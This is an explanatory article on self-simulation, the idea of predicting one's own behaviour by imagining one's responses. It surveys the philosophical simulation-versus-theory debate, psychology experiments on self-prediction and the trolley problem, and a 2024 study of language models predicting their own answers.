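# Self-simulation: learning about oneself by imagining one's own responses

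## What is self-simulation?

Self-simulation is a way of predicting one's own behaviour. An agent imagines a situation, decides what to do as it ordinarily would, and takes that decision as a prediction of how it would act. For example, someone lying in bed who wonders what she would do if she heard footsteps in the basement would naturally imagine hearing them and see what she decides. Philosophers of mind have discussed this procedure since the 1980s, mostly to explain how people understand one another. Since 2024, researchers have also asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, do something similar when they predict their own answers.

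The footsteps example comes from the philosopher Robert Gordon's paper *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (1986). In the passage, as Davies (1994) quotes it in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Gordon imagines the actual world with only the sound added and asks himself, "what shall I do now?" He answers with a statement of intention. The statement is pretence, since he is not about to do anything, but he bases it on what he really believes and wants. He believes that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder, and he would hate to have an intruder in the basement. Nearly everything that goes into the decision, apart from the made-up sound, is his own, so the result might tell him something about himself.

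The procedure has four steps:

1. Imagine the situation. Call it *s*: it is night, and there are footsteps in the basement.
2. Let the usual decision process, *f*, run on *s* without acting on the outcome.
3. Obtain the result, *f(s)*: say, "lock the bedroom door and phone the police".
4. Work out the property that the question was about, *g(f(s))*. If the question was "would I go downstairs?", the answer is no.

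Someone who only asks "what would I do?" hardly notices the last step, because the imagined response is already the answer. But many questions about oneself concern a feature of the response, such as whether it would be brave or truthful, and a person can predict the response correctly and still misjudge that feature.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain clearly how a decision process could run without producing an action, although they go on to argue that people do not in fact predict one another this way. In their sketch, which they admit is over-simplified, a person's beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making system, which passes its decisions to the mechanisms that control movement. Taking the system "off-line" means disconnecting it from those mechanisms. If it is then given a pretend belief, such as that there is a burglar in the basement, it reaches a decision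 in the ordinary way, but the decision serves as a forecast instead of causing an action.

### Two other routes to the same forecast

The woman in bed could have reached her answer differently. She might reason that most people who hear a noise at night stay where they are, and that she is more timid than most. This would be a theory-based prediction, which draws on general beliefs about how people of some kind behave and doesn't require her to run her own decision process on the case. Or she might predict from her record, remembering that she heard noises twice last winter and both times lay still until they stopped. "Self-prediction" means any forecast of one's own behaviour, so it covers all of these methods.

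Stich and Nichols explain the difference between theory and simulation with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate it from the specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and put it in a wind tunnel. The second method needs a bit of theory too, because she has to know which properties of the plane to copy, but she can then observe how the model behaves instead of calculating it.

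Someone who only imagines a wind tunnel has to predict how a plane will behave from what she already knows about planes. Imagining her own decisions may be different, because she has the mind she wants to predict and may be able to run it on the imagined situation.

The main attraction of self-simulation is that, if the process itself produces the answer, the predictor needs no prior belief about how she decides. She may then learn something she could not have justified beforehand. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and a co-author argue that mental simulation in general is a form of learning distinct from both inference and observation. For example, a person can find the angle at which water would spill from a glass by imagining tilting it, and may still not know what her answer is based on.

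A prediction from the record lacks this independence, because anyone who had kept a diary of the woman's nights could make the same forecast, and perhaps a more honest one. But only she can predict her choice by running her own decision process. Philosophers say a person has privileged access when she has a way of knowing about herself that an equally informed outsider lacks, and self-simulation may be an example. Self-simulation is not always the best method, though. Someone who knows that she hates violent films can predict her review of one without imagining herself watching it.

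People can also mix the routes, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which one someone has taken. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* describes two experiments in which 1,001 adults played Battleship or Hangman after seeing the solution, and tried to play as though they had not seen it. They needed about as many guesses as genuine players, uncertainty about a move affected their decision time in much the same way, and their peers could not detect the pretence. But "model-based" is an important qualification, because self-simulation in Gordon's sense runs the mind itself. A person who consults a model of how her mind works is closer to the engineer with the textbook, even if the textbook is about her.

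### When the forecast is true

In 1989, Alvin Goldman, another early defender of simulation, gave conditions for its success, which Davies quotes. A simulation of a mental process ends in the same state as the original if both start from the same (or relevantly similar) state and the same process drives both. The person simulating does not need to know what the process is or how it works.

Even when the target is oneself and the process is one's own, these conditions can fail, because hearing real footsteps and imagining them are two different occasions. For the forecast to be true, the imagined situation has to resemble the real one, the process has to run off-line as it would in the real situation, and the predictor has to read off the result correctly.

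The resemblance only has to hold in the respects that affect the decision. The colour of the basement door probably makes no difference. Being alone in the house may well make one, and so may being half asleep with a pounding heart, since *s* includes the person's state as well as the basement's. Someone who imagines the noise but leaves out the fear still gets a definite answer, so she doesn't notice the omission. Removing something from the imagined situation can be as hard as adding it. People who have learned a fact tend to misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when warned about this.

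Even when the imagined situation is accurate, self-simulation can mislead if the process works differently when nothing depends on it. A pretend decision to go downstairs has no consequences, so the off-line process might be bolder or more decent than the real one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

Using the same mechanism for real and imagined decisions is neither necessary for an accurate forecast nor enough to guarantee one. Jane Heal, who defends a version of the simulation view, once raised the possibility that the mind has two decision-making mechanisms, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones, which follow exactly the same principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) discusses this case at some length because it is a problem for definitions of simulation that require a shared mechanism. The woman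 in bed could still forecast accurately with two mechanisms that always agreed, but a single mechanism would mislead her if it behaved differently under pretence.

A person can also misinterpret the response she imagines. Suppose she imagines the footsteps, finds herself deciding to stay under the covers, and reports that she would "keep calm". The simulation may have been flawless and only the description wrong. This risk grows with the amount of interpretation the question requires. She has little room for error in answering "Would I go downstairs?", but much more in answering "Am I a coward?", because she has to judge what staying in bed shows about her character.

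How exact the procedure has to be also depends on *g*. If the question is only whether she would go downstairs, it does not matter that she imagined phoning the police and would in fact have phoned her brother. Coarse questions can be answered correctly despite many such errors, but they are also easier to answer correctly by luck, so one correct forecast is weak evidence that the conditions held.

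Predicting somebody else adds a fourth condition: the other agent's decision process has to resemble one's own. A chess player who asks what she would do in her opponent's seat is relying on it. As Davies reports, Gordon did not think that one should simply transfer one's own answer. The predictor "tries to make adjustments for relevant differences", which means pretending to have the other person's beliefs, aims and traits as well as standing in his place. Gordon's name for leaving the adjustments out is "total projection". (Projection, more generally, is the use of one's own actual or imagined response as an estimate of another's.)

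Such adjustments mostly change the inputs to the process. They can deal with an opponent who has not noticed the threat to her queen. It is much less clear that they can deal with one who weighs risks in a way the predictor cannot reproduce, because the difference then lies in *f*, which the predictor is borrowing.

Gordon has since put more weight on how little adjusting people need to do. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) asks why a system should build a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a "stand-in" for them. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the one before and stores only the differences. On this view, whatever a person takes to be a fact is treated as a fact for everybody by default, and the brain does extra work only for the exceptions. This argument from efficiency gives a reason to expect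 brains to work this way, but the accuracy of the predictions depends on how alike the agents are.

### From people to language models

The modern discussion began in 1986 with two papers, Gordon's and Jane Heal's *Replication and Functionalism*. Both opposed the then-dominant view that people predict one another using a largely unconscious theory of what makes people act. Gordon was struck by how well people predict their own actions, so he started with that case and then extended the method to predicting other people. Most of the later debate was about predicting other people.

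Language models revived interest in the first-person case. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers developers set by training it to predict how texts continue. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's text, called the prompt, goes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output, and the model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, so an answer of fifty tokens takes fifty forward passes. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the numbers somewhat and thereby changes the model's behaviour.

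In *Looking Inward* (October 2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues finetuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, and proposed self-simulation as a possible explanation of the results. One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". A model given this sentence might continue with "Fuji", which is its object-level response. The researchers instead ask the model what the second character of its response would have been if it had received the sentence. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

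The steps are the same as in the footsteps example. The quoted sentence is *s*, the model's usual computation is *f*, "Fuji" is *f(s)*, and *g* picks out the second character. Binder and colleagues did not let the models write anything before answering, so the network would have to simulate the response and extract the letter internally. They suggest that earlier layers compute "Fuji" and later ones extract "u". They acknowledge that this is speculation, since their experiments measured how well models predict themselves and did not examine the layers.

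A model is in some ways much better placed to simulate itself than the woman in bed is. The question can contain the imagined situation word for word, so the imagined *s* differs very little from the real *s*, apart from the opening words that ask the model to suppose it. The model's forecast is also easier to check than hers, because a researcher can submit the same prompt directly and look at the response.

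The difficulty is in the later steps. Even people find it tricky to pick a letter out of a word they haven't written down. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant worked through an example whose answer was "Honduras" and gave its third letter as "o" instead of "n".

The comparison between models and people took its present form in that discussion, on the forum LessWrong in the same month. A sceptic had suggested that finetuning only teaches a model to ignore the words "if you were asked" and answer the question that remains. Felix Binder, the paper's first author, replied that even this simple procedure could lead a model to true facts about itself, and that people learn about themselves in the same way. His example was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. He wrote that if you imagine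 being there and see whether you pull the lever, you may learn something new about your values, such as whether you are a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Binder suggested a use for self-simulation unrelated to self-knowledge. If a model's training text includes the outputs of an earlier, similar model, the new model's own default behaviour can help it predict that text. He thought people may do this too, when they use their own habits to predict what others would do.

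## Do people predict themselves by simulation or by theory?

People often feel as though they predict themselves by simulation, but this feeling is weak evidence that they do. Stich and Nichols ask their readers how many windows they have at home. Almost everyone reports imagining walking from room to room and counting, yet the answer has to come from stored knowledge of the house. Similarly, the woman who imagines footsteps in her basement may vividly picture the dark bedroom and find herself phoning the police, while her prediction comes from unconscious beliefs about how people behave.

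Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence, especially in the mistakes people make. Most of this evidence concerns predictions about other people, but both sides also apply their accounts to self-prediction.

### How Gordon, Heal and Goldman differ

All three hold that people use their own minds, whereas the rival view says they use a theory of minds. They disagree about how much a person has to know about her own mental states to do this, which affects the last part of self-simulation, where she reads off the result.

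The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three stages in Goldman's account. Suppose the woman wants to know what her brother would do about the footsteps. She imagines having his beliefs and desires, and her decision mechanism produces a pretend decision. She then introspects this state and classifies it as a decision, and finally attributes it to him. Goldman thinks of introspection as a kind of inner detector that takes a state's neural properties as input and outputs its category. The woman also has to make an effort to "quarantine" her own fears and preferences so that they don't affect the simulation. When she predicts herself, she has less to quarantine because most of her real beliefs and desires are the right ones to use, but she still has to introspect.

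Gordon thinks people can simulate others without first identifying their own mental states. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who pointed out that people settle whether they believe something by asking whether it is true. To find out if I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, I think about the two cities, not about my mind. Gordon calls this an "ascent routine" and thinks people can use it inside a simulation. Someone simulating her brother makes him the "I" of the imagined scene and then considers how things look from there. In his recent paper, Gordon complains that many supporters of simulation, and most of its critics, have turned it into the old argument from analogy, in which a person first identifies her own mental states and then infers that others have similar ones. He thinks people start instead from shared facts, such as a puddle in the path.

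Goldman treats simulation as a hypothesis in cognitive science, which experiments could refute. Heal thinks we can know a priori, without experiments, that simulation has a substantial role in how people understand each other. Her claim is also narrower than Goldman's, because she limits simulation to cases where one thought leads rationally to another. If you want sushi and believe you can order it from a certain restaurant, I can imagine having the same desire and belief and work out that you will phone the restaurant. But if you have taken a drug, I can't work out its effects on you by imagining that I have taken it, so I need information about the drug.

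### The theory that people may be using

The rival account is called the theory-theory. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols describe its central idea as an internally represented body of information, "or perhaps mis-information", about how psychological processes produce behaviour. One of its principles might be that if a person wants something and believes a certain action will get it, then, other things being equal, they will decide on that action. People need not be able to state such principles, just as speakers of a language can tell which sentences are grammatical without being able to state the rules. Some theory-theorists think children build up this knowledge as scientists do, by testing hypotheses, while others think much of it is innate.

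On this view, the woman in bed predicts herself with the same theory she would use on a neighbour. She probably knows more about herself than about the neighbour, but she applies the knowledge in the same way.

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a simulator needs a theory only when the target, like a bridge, works very differently from her. This reply is strongest for self-prediction, because the simulator and the target are the same person.

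Stich and Nichols also dispute that simulation is the simpler method. A simulator already has a decision-making system, but she needs extra machinery to run it off-line. A theory-user has to store a lot of information about people, but she can apply it with roughly the machinery she already uses to predict falling objects. Stich and Nichols conclude that neither side can gain much by appealing to simplicity until somebody builds working models to compare, which seems fair.

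### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols's main objection to simulation is that it should make people better at predicting themselves than they are. Someone who runs her own decision process should reproduce its quirks, including those she has never heard of, just as a model plane in a wind tunnel can behave in ways its engineer didn't expect. If she used a theory instead, she would miss any quirk the theory left out. So if people regularly fail to foresee their own quirks, they are probably using a theory. The neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe revived this objection in 2005 as "the argument from error".

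Social psychology offers many examples of responses that people fail to predict. In one experiment, shoppers examined a row of identical nightgowns or pantyhose, rated their quality and kept the one they chose. Most people who imagine this expect to say that the garments all look much the same and to pick one at random, but the shoppers strongly preferred those on the right. Almost all of them denied that position had influenced them. In other experiments, researchers convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and people kept believing this even after the researchers revealed that the evidence was made up. Even professionals had failed to foresee this effect, since a generation of psychologists had assumed that explaining the trick would remove the belief.

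The longest dispute was over a lottery experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975). Office workers bought one-dollar tickets. Some chose their ticket from several, and others took the one the seller handed them. On the morning of the draw, the seller tried to buy the tickets back. People who had been given no choice asked for $1.96 on average, and people who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the experiment to large classes of undergraduates, and almost none predicted that they would behave this way.

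The classroom demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems, because Stich and Nichols ask the reader to imagine both roles in turn, whereas each of Langer's subjects was in only one. Someone who compares the two cases can see that a chosen ticket is no more likely to win, and may name the same price for both just to be consistent. Simulation theorists can also reply that the students had the wrong inputs, since a short description in a lecture hall leaves out most of what it was like to pick a ticket and carry it around.

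To answer this reply, Nichols, Stich and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. Observers watched a videotape of a subject receiving a ticket, working through a set of grammar questions and being asked for a selling price. The observers, drawn at random from the same pool as the original subjects, had the same answer sheets and tried to predict both the grammar answers and the price. The original subjects asked for more when they had chosen the ticket, but the observers did not predict this difference.

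In *Choice or No Choice* (1995), Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues reported four failed attempts to reproduce the original difference under the conditions Nichols and colleagues had used. They concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors, and that it is a poor test of how accurate simulation is until researchers understand it better. They suggested that the amount of personal contact or the task subjects did while waiting might matter. They also suspected that the videotape had an influence, since watching a person might encourage observers to read his behaviour instead of simulating him.

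Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that the failures might reflect a difference between Austrian and American subjects. More importantly, they argued that the causes of the effect didn't matter, because whatever made their subjects ask for more was presumably on the tape for the observers to see. People successfully predict each other every day from less information, for instance when they judge whether a driver will let them into traffic. If simulation needs better conditions than the tape provided, it can't explain much everyday prediction. Nor can it if seeing a person discourages simulation, as had been suggested, because people can usually see whoever they are predicting.

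These are good points, but the replication problem remains. Nichols and colleagues accept that their argument would fail if there were no Langer effect. They also say that the effect needn't be easy to reproduce, because simulation should match whatever result the first group happened to give. But that holds only if the observers could have picked up on what caused the result. The difference between the two groups may have arisen by chance, which is hard to dismiss after four failed replications. If it did, nothing on the tape would have allowed even a perfect simulator to predict it.

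Nichols and colleagues cite a better example in the same reply, which is about self-prediction. People tend to ask more for an object once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler (1995) showed a university class a mug with the school's logo. About half the students imagined owning it and marked, for forty sums from 25 cents to ten dollars, whether they would keep the mug or trade it. Then every student received a mug and made the same choices for real money. In one group, students predicted they would trade the mug for $3.73 on average, but they actually wanted $5.40. Students who had made no forecast wanted $6.46, so forecasting may have lowered the real price and made the error look smaller.

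Here the predictor and the person she predicts have the same mind, so a difference between minds can't explain a bad simulation. The students had also handled the mug and had only to imagine that it was theirs. Nichols and colleagues argue that if pretence fails in a case this simple, it must be very unreliable, which would leave people's many correct forecasts unexplained. They think the students predicted wrongly because they lacked information about the endowment effect.

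A simulation theorist can still say that imagined ownership lacks the attachment that real ownership brings. The trouble is that she could say something similar about almost any error, because there will always be some difference between an imagined situation and a real one. Theory-theorists have the same freedom, since they can put any error down to a gap in the theory. The mug experiment would count more clearly against simulation if someone could show that the missing ingredient was one that people can imagine perfectly well. As it stands, it shows that the students' procedure, whatever it was, got their own price wrong. (Simulation theorists have errors of their own to point to, such as people's habit of assuming that others know what they themselves know.)

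### Self-knowledge as mindreading turned inwards

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than the theory-theorists who only doubt that people simulate. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people know their own minds through the same interpretive faculty they use to understand others. In his view, a person has more evidence about herself, including her inner speech and mental images, but she still has to interpret it.

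Carruthers makes two objections to Goldman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If understanding others depends on introspection, there could be creatures that know their own minds but can't read anyone else's. There should also be people who can still introspect after damage that impaired their mindreading. Carruthers says that no such creatures or people are known. He also objects that Gordon's ascent routine works at best for beliefs. I may learn what I believe by asking whether Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, but it is hard to see which question about the world would show me that I am wondering or afraid. Gordon's approach does help with decisions, though, because the woman in bed can ask what to do, and her answer expresses a decision without her having to search her mind for one.

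The classic evidence for a view like Carruthers's comes from a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They reviewed experiments, including the one with the identical garments, in which people gave mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. They also gave outsiders only a description of an experiment and asked what would influence someone in that situation. The outsiders' answers closely resembled the subjects' explanations. If the subjects had been reporting causes they could observe in themselves, they should have done better than people who weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using shared ideas about what usually makes people act.

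This is strong evidence about explanations, but self-simulation produces predictions. A shopper who imagined the row of nightgowns might find herself reaching for the one on the right without knowing why. Her prediction would be correct, though her explanation could be as wrong as everybody else's. So a person who lacks access to the causes of her choices can still predict them by running the process that makes them. The garment example is a problem for simulation because people don't foresee the choice either.

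### When one's own experience shapes what one expects of others

If people understand others by reusing their own minds, they should draw on their own case when it is relevant, but young children sometimes don't. Stich and Nichols describe experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues (1988) in which two children looked into a container and agreed that it held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into a bag while one of the children couldn't see, and told that child about the move. Four-year-olds who were told about the move worked out what was in the bag. But when the other child was told instead, a substantial majority said that the other child didn't know what was in it.

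A child who simulated should have got this right, because she only had to imagine being told and draw the same conclusion she had drawn herself. Wimmer and colleagues think that the children were using an incomplete theory, which included seeing as a source of knowledge but not yet inference. They suggest that young children answer questions about themselves by just checking whether they have an answer. Children can get their own case right this way without using a theory or a simulation.

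Great apes seem to make more use of their own experience, at least with a simpler problem. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) let chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans try out one of two barriers that looked alike from a distance, though up close one was opaque and the other see-through. The apes then watched a film in which a person was looking for an object, and the object was moved while he was behind a barrier of this kind. Eye tracking showed that apes that had found the barrier opaque tended to look towards where he had last seen the object, as though they expected him to search there, while apes that had found it see-through did not.

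Both groups saw the same film, so a simple rule such as "people search where they last saw things" can't explain why they differed. The apes must have used what they had learned at the barrier. An ape might have reused its own experience of having its view blocked, as simulation theorists would expect, or it might have learned and applied the general fact that nobody can see through that sort of barrier. The experiment was also about what another agent can see, which is very different from predicting one's own decisions.

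### What hybrid accounts concede

Most researchers now think that people use both methods. Even Nichols and Stich, who in 1992 had advised philosophers not to take off-line simulation seriously, later defended a mixed account in which people rely mainly on theory and supplement it with simulation. Carruthers has defended one too. Stich and Nichols (1997) argued in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* that asking which side wins isn't useful because "simulation" covers so many different processes. And Jerry Fodor pointed out that if the decision-making system itself applies a tacit theory of decision, then someone who runs it off-line is simulating and using a theory at once.

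Mixed accounts that rely mainly on simulation still leave a substantial role for theory. If I know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can infer that he is happy without imagining anything. Simulationists answer that I may need to put myself in his place to notice exceptions, such as a day when a dollar would only remind him of a loss. Saxe, who favors theory, agreed in a 2020 letter quoted by Gordon that people mostly explain actions by facts and mention beliefs only as exceptions or corrections. Gordon welcomes this but thinks it fits simulation better, because a system that reuses its own planning automatically uses the facts it already has, while a separate theory would have to import them.

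Perner's *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* distinguishes simulating the content of a thought from simulating a person's attitude to it. He meant the distinction to capture a growing agreement that simulation is almost indispensable in some cases and contested, if not impossible, in others. Heal limits simulation to rational thinking, which makes her version the least vulnerable to the argument from error. A garment's place in a row is no reason to prefer it, discredited evidence is no reason to go on believing, and choosing a lottery ticket doesn't make it more likely to win. If simulation covers only the steps people take for reasons, it should fail in these cases.

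The drawback of Heal's restriction is that simulation covers only part of what a person might want to know about herself. The woman in bed can work out by simulation that she would phone the police, because her belief in an intruder gives her a reason to. She may also freeze for a minute before she reaches for the phone, but on Heal's account she can foresee that only from what she knows about fear or remembers about herself.

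## What can imagining the trolley problem tell you about your values?

People usually have reasons for acting on their values, so values look like a better subject for self-simulation than freezing in fear. The usual example is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in a 1967 paper about abortion. In her version, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it from a track where five men are working onto a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander. In her switch case, he can divert a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In her footbridge case, he stands on a bridge beside a large man and can save the five only by pushing the man off so that his body stops the trolley.

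Most people would divert the trolley, and far fewer would push the man, although both acts kill one person to save five. In his exchange with Conway in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kahane explains that Foot and Thomson didn't mean these cases as hard choices. Foot thought it obvious that the tram should change tracks. The hard part is finding a principle that explains why the two cases differ. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which says it can be permissible to harm someone as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. Diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect, whereas pushing the man works only because his body stops the trolley.

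Someone who imagines the switch case and concludes that she is a consequentialist makes two inferences. She first infers that she would pull the lever, and from this she infers that she judges acts by their results. Experiments with real stakes can test the first inference, but the second may be wrong even if the first is right.

### What a common response reveals

People with very different values would pull the lever. A consequentialist would do it because five deaths are worse than one. A believer in double effect could do it too, since the one death is only a side effect. Someone with no general view about right and wrong might pull it because she can't bear to watch five people die.

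Bayes' rule tells us how far a response should change her opinion of herself. If *C* is the hypothesis that she is a consequentialist and *R* is her response, then

P(*C* given *R*) = P(*R* given *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*R*).

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose she begins by giving *C* a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that 95% of consequentialists and 78% of other people would pull the lever, and that 85% of consequentialists and 40% of others would push the man.

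| What she finds she would do | Consequentialists who would do it | Others who would do it | Probability that she is a consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 95% | 78% | 0.55 |
| Leave the lever alone | 5% | 22% | 0.19 |
| Push the man | 85% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Not push the man | 15% | 60% | 0.20 |

For the lever, the calculation is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.39), or about 0.55, so she has learned very little. She would have learned much more by finding that she'd leave the lever alone, but few people find that. She also can't treat pulling and pushing as independent evidence. Nearly everyone who would push would presumably also pull, so once she knows she would push, learning that she would pull adds almost nothing.

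The real response rates are somewhat lower than the invented ones. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website about moral dilemmas. On average across countries, 81% favoured the sacrifice at the switch and 51% at the footbridge, compared with the 86.5% and 62.5% implied by the invented figures. In a third case, where the side track loops back and the one person's body stops the trolley, the average was 72%. The order of support across the three cases was the same in every country.

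The response rate limits how much she can learn about any value from her response. Even if everyone with that value would pull the lever, pulling can't raise the probability that she holds it by a factor of more than 1/0.81, or about 1.23. A probability of 0.50 could rise to 0.62 at most, and one of 0.10 only to 0.12. At the footbridge, the limit is a factor of 1/0.51, or almost 2.

These figures come from volunteers. About 20,000 of them filled in an optional survey, and of those, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. The question on the website was "What should the man in blue do?", so people were judging what a stranger should do, not predicting their own behaviour.

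Awad and colleagues also found that people supported sacrifice less in countries where it is harder to make new friends and leave old ones (a correlation of 0.67 between support and this kind of mobility in the switch case). They suggest that because supporters of sacrifice often seem untrustworthy, people in these countries have more to lose by supporting it, and may even come to find it unthinkable. This correlation is between countries, so it doesn't explain any one person's answer. But if they are right, a woman who can't imagine pushing the man may be learning partly about what people around her would think of it.

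Philosophers are no easier to classify by what they would do with the lever, although they are more likely than most people to hold an explicit moral theory. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 63.4% of the philosophers who answered the question thought one ought to switch, while 30.6% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism. Even if all the consequentialists favoured switching, they would make up less than half of the group that did. Only 22.0% favoured pushing the man, so some philosophers who lean toward consequentialism must not have endorsed the act their theory seems to require. The 30.6% figure also makes a starting probability of 0.5 look generous. If she started from 0.3, the invented response rates would take her to 0.34 for pulling the lever and 0.48 for pushing the man.

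### Whether people who would sacrifice one care more about everyone

Someone who finds that she would push the man might instead conclude that she cares about everyone's welfare equally. This impartial concern is central to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which people should maximise total welfare.

In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in four online studies of American adults. Participants judged footbridge-like cases, in which someone has to attack one person to save several. In the third study, 190 people also said whether the rich should help poor people abroad and whether we should make sacrifices for future generations. Their answers barely correlated with how wrong they thought it was to sacrifice someone (*r* = −.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and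 1 or −1 a perfect one).

A person might care about distant strangers but doubt that aid reaches them, so the fourth study, with 232 people, made the benefits explicit. In one case, a man could save either his mother or an important peacemaker. Answers to these cases again had almost no correlation with the sacrificial judgments (*r* = −.04). In three of the four studies, however, people who were more accepting of sacrifice scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, such as not being concerned about life's "losers".

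The measures of impartial concern were mostly statements of opinion. When participants in the fourth study could give up to a dollar of their own money to charity, the amount they gave was unrelated to either set of judgments, perhaps because the sums were tiny. Still, the study is better evidence that the two kinds of moral opinion are separate than that either one reveals how a person behaves.

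Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, partly by defining a utilitarian judgment as one that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives. This definition makes it easier for someone to establish that they have made a utilitarian judgment, but it tells them less about why they made it.

They also reanalysed the psychology with a method called process dissociation, which compares ordinary dilemmas, where harm brings the better outcome, with altered versions where it doesn't. If a person rejects harm in a proportion *a* of the altered versions and a proportion *b* of the ordinary dilemmas, her sensitivity to outcomes is *U* = *a* − *b*, and her tendency to reject harm regardless of outcomes is *D* = *b* / (1 − *U*).

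In another invented example, Anna rejects harm in nine of ten cases where it does too little good and in four of ten where it does enough, so her *U* is 0.5 and her *D* is 0.8. Ben rejects it in five of ten and four of ten, so his *U* is 0.1 and his *D* is 0.44. In ordinary dilemmas, where the harm does enough good, they would look alike, since both accept the sacrifice six times out of ten. But Anna pays attention to what the sacrifice achieves, while Ben accepts it mostly because he objects less to hurting people.

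With this method, Conway and colleagues found that people with more antisocial traits were less inclined to reject harm, but no more sensitive to outcomes. They also found that ordinary people's sacrificial judgments partly reflected moral concern about minimising harm. So Kahane's correlations may have grouped people like Anna with people like Ben. These findings help justify using the dilemmas in research, but they don't show that you can infer your values from a single imagined case. Conway et al. (2024) say in *Is it fair to kill one to save five* that the two measures describe patterns of response, not philosophical commitments.

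In their later exchange, Conway and Kahane agree that a person's answer to a dilemma doesn't reveal her moral theory. Conway calls the inference a "non sequitur" and compares it to explaining why someone rents an apartment by saying she believes in "apartmentness", when her reasons probably involve cost, size and location. Philosophers who call themselves consequentialists do endorse sacrifice more often than others do, but other people may endorse it for different reasons.

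A person could learn more by imagining several cases and changing one thing at a time. If she would push the man to save five people's lives but not to spare them a few bruises, outcomes matter to her. To find out whether she cares about strangers impartially, she would need to imagine a different kind of choice, such as giving away a large part of her income. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues distinguish between accepting harm to one person to save more people and having impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

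### What I would do, what is right and how I would feel

Imagining the footbridge case can answer at least three questions: whether pushing the man would be right, whether you would do it, and how you would feel afterward. A woman may think that pushing him would be right, find that she couldn't do it, and expect to feel sick for years if she did. These answers don't contradict each other, but it would be hard to say which one reveals her values.

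In the second of the four studies, Kahane and colleagues asked 283 people whether the sacrifice was right and whether they thought they could carry it out. The answers correlated at *r* = .58, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. People with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they could do it, even after the researchers adjusted for how right or wrong each person thought the act was. People also rated themselves more likely to go through with it when the sacrifice would save their own lives too. Both findings rest on people's predictions about themselves. So when someone finds that she could push the man, she may be learning how squeamish she is, or how much she wants to live, as well as what she values.

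Binder's trolley example begins with how you would act. For someone who wants to know her moral views, it seems more direct to ask what would be right. If she imagines deciding to push a man off a bridge, the decision is only pretend, because there is no man and no bridge. But if she judges that pushing someone in those circumstances would be wrong, that is already her real opinion about such cases, though it could be mistaken, and being there might change it.

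Her imagined feelings are harder to interpret. Her horror at the thought of pushing someone might reflect a conviction that it is wrong to use people as tools, or it might be the same horror she would feel at performing an amputation she knew was necessary.

### Discovering a value or making up one's mind

Gordon's question about the footsteps was "what shall I do now?", which people normally answer by deciding. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that we also know many of our own attitudes this way. If someone asks whether I intend to go to a party, I usually consider whether to go rather than look for evidence about myself. Moran calls this the deliberative stance and contrasts it with a theoretical stance, in which I study myself as I might study anyone else.

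He takes an example from Sartre about a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as just another fact about his psychology, it will look flimsy, because he has broken such resolutions before. It can keep him away from the tables only if he still stands by his reasons for making it. On this view, when a woman imagines pulling the lever, she may be deciding what matters in such a case, and she knows the result because it is her own conclusion.

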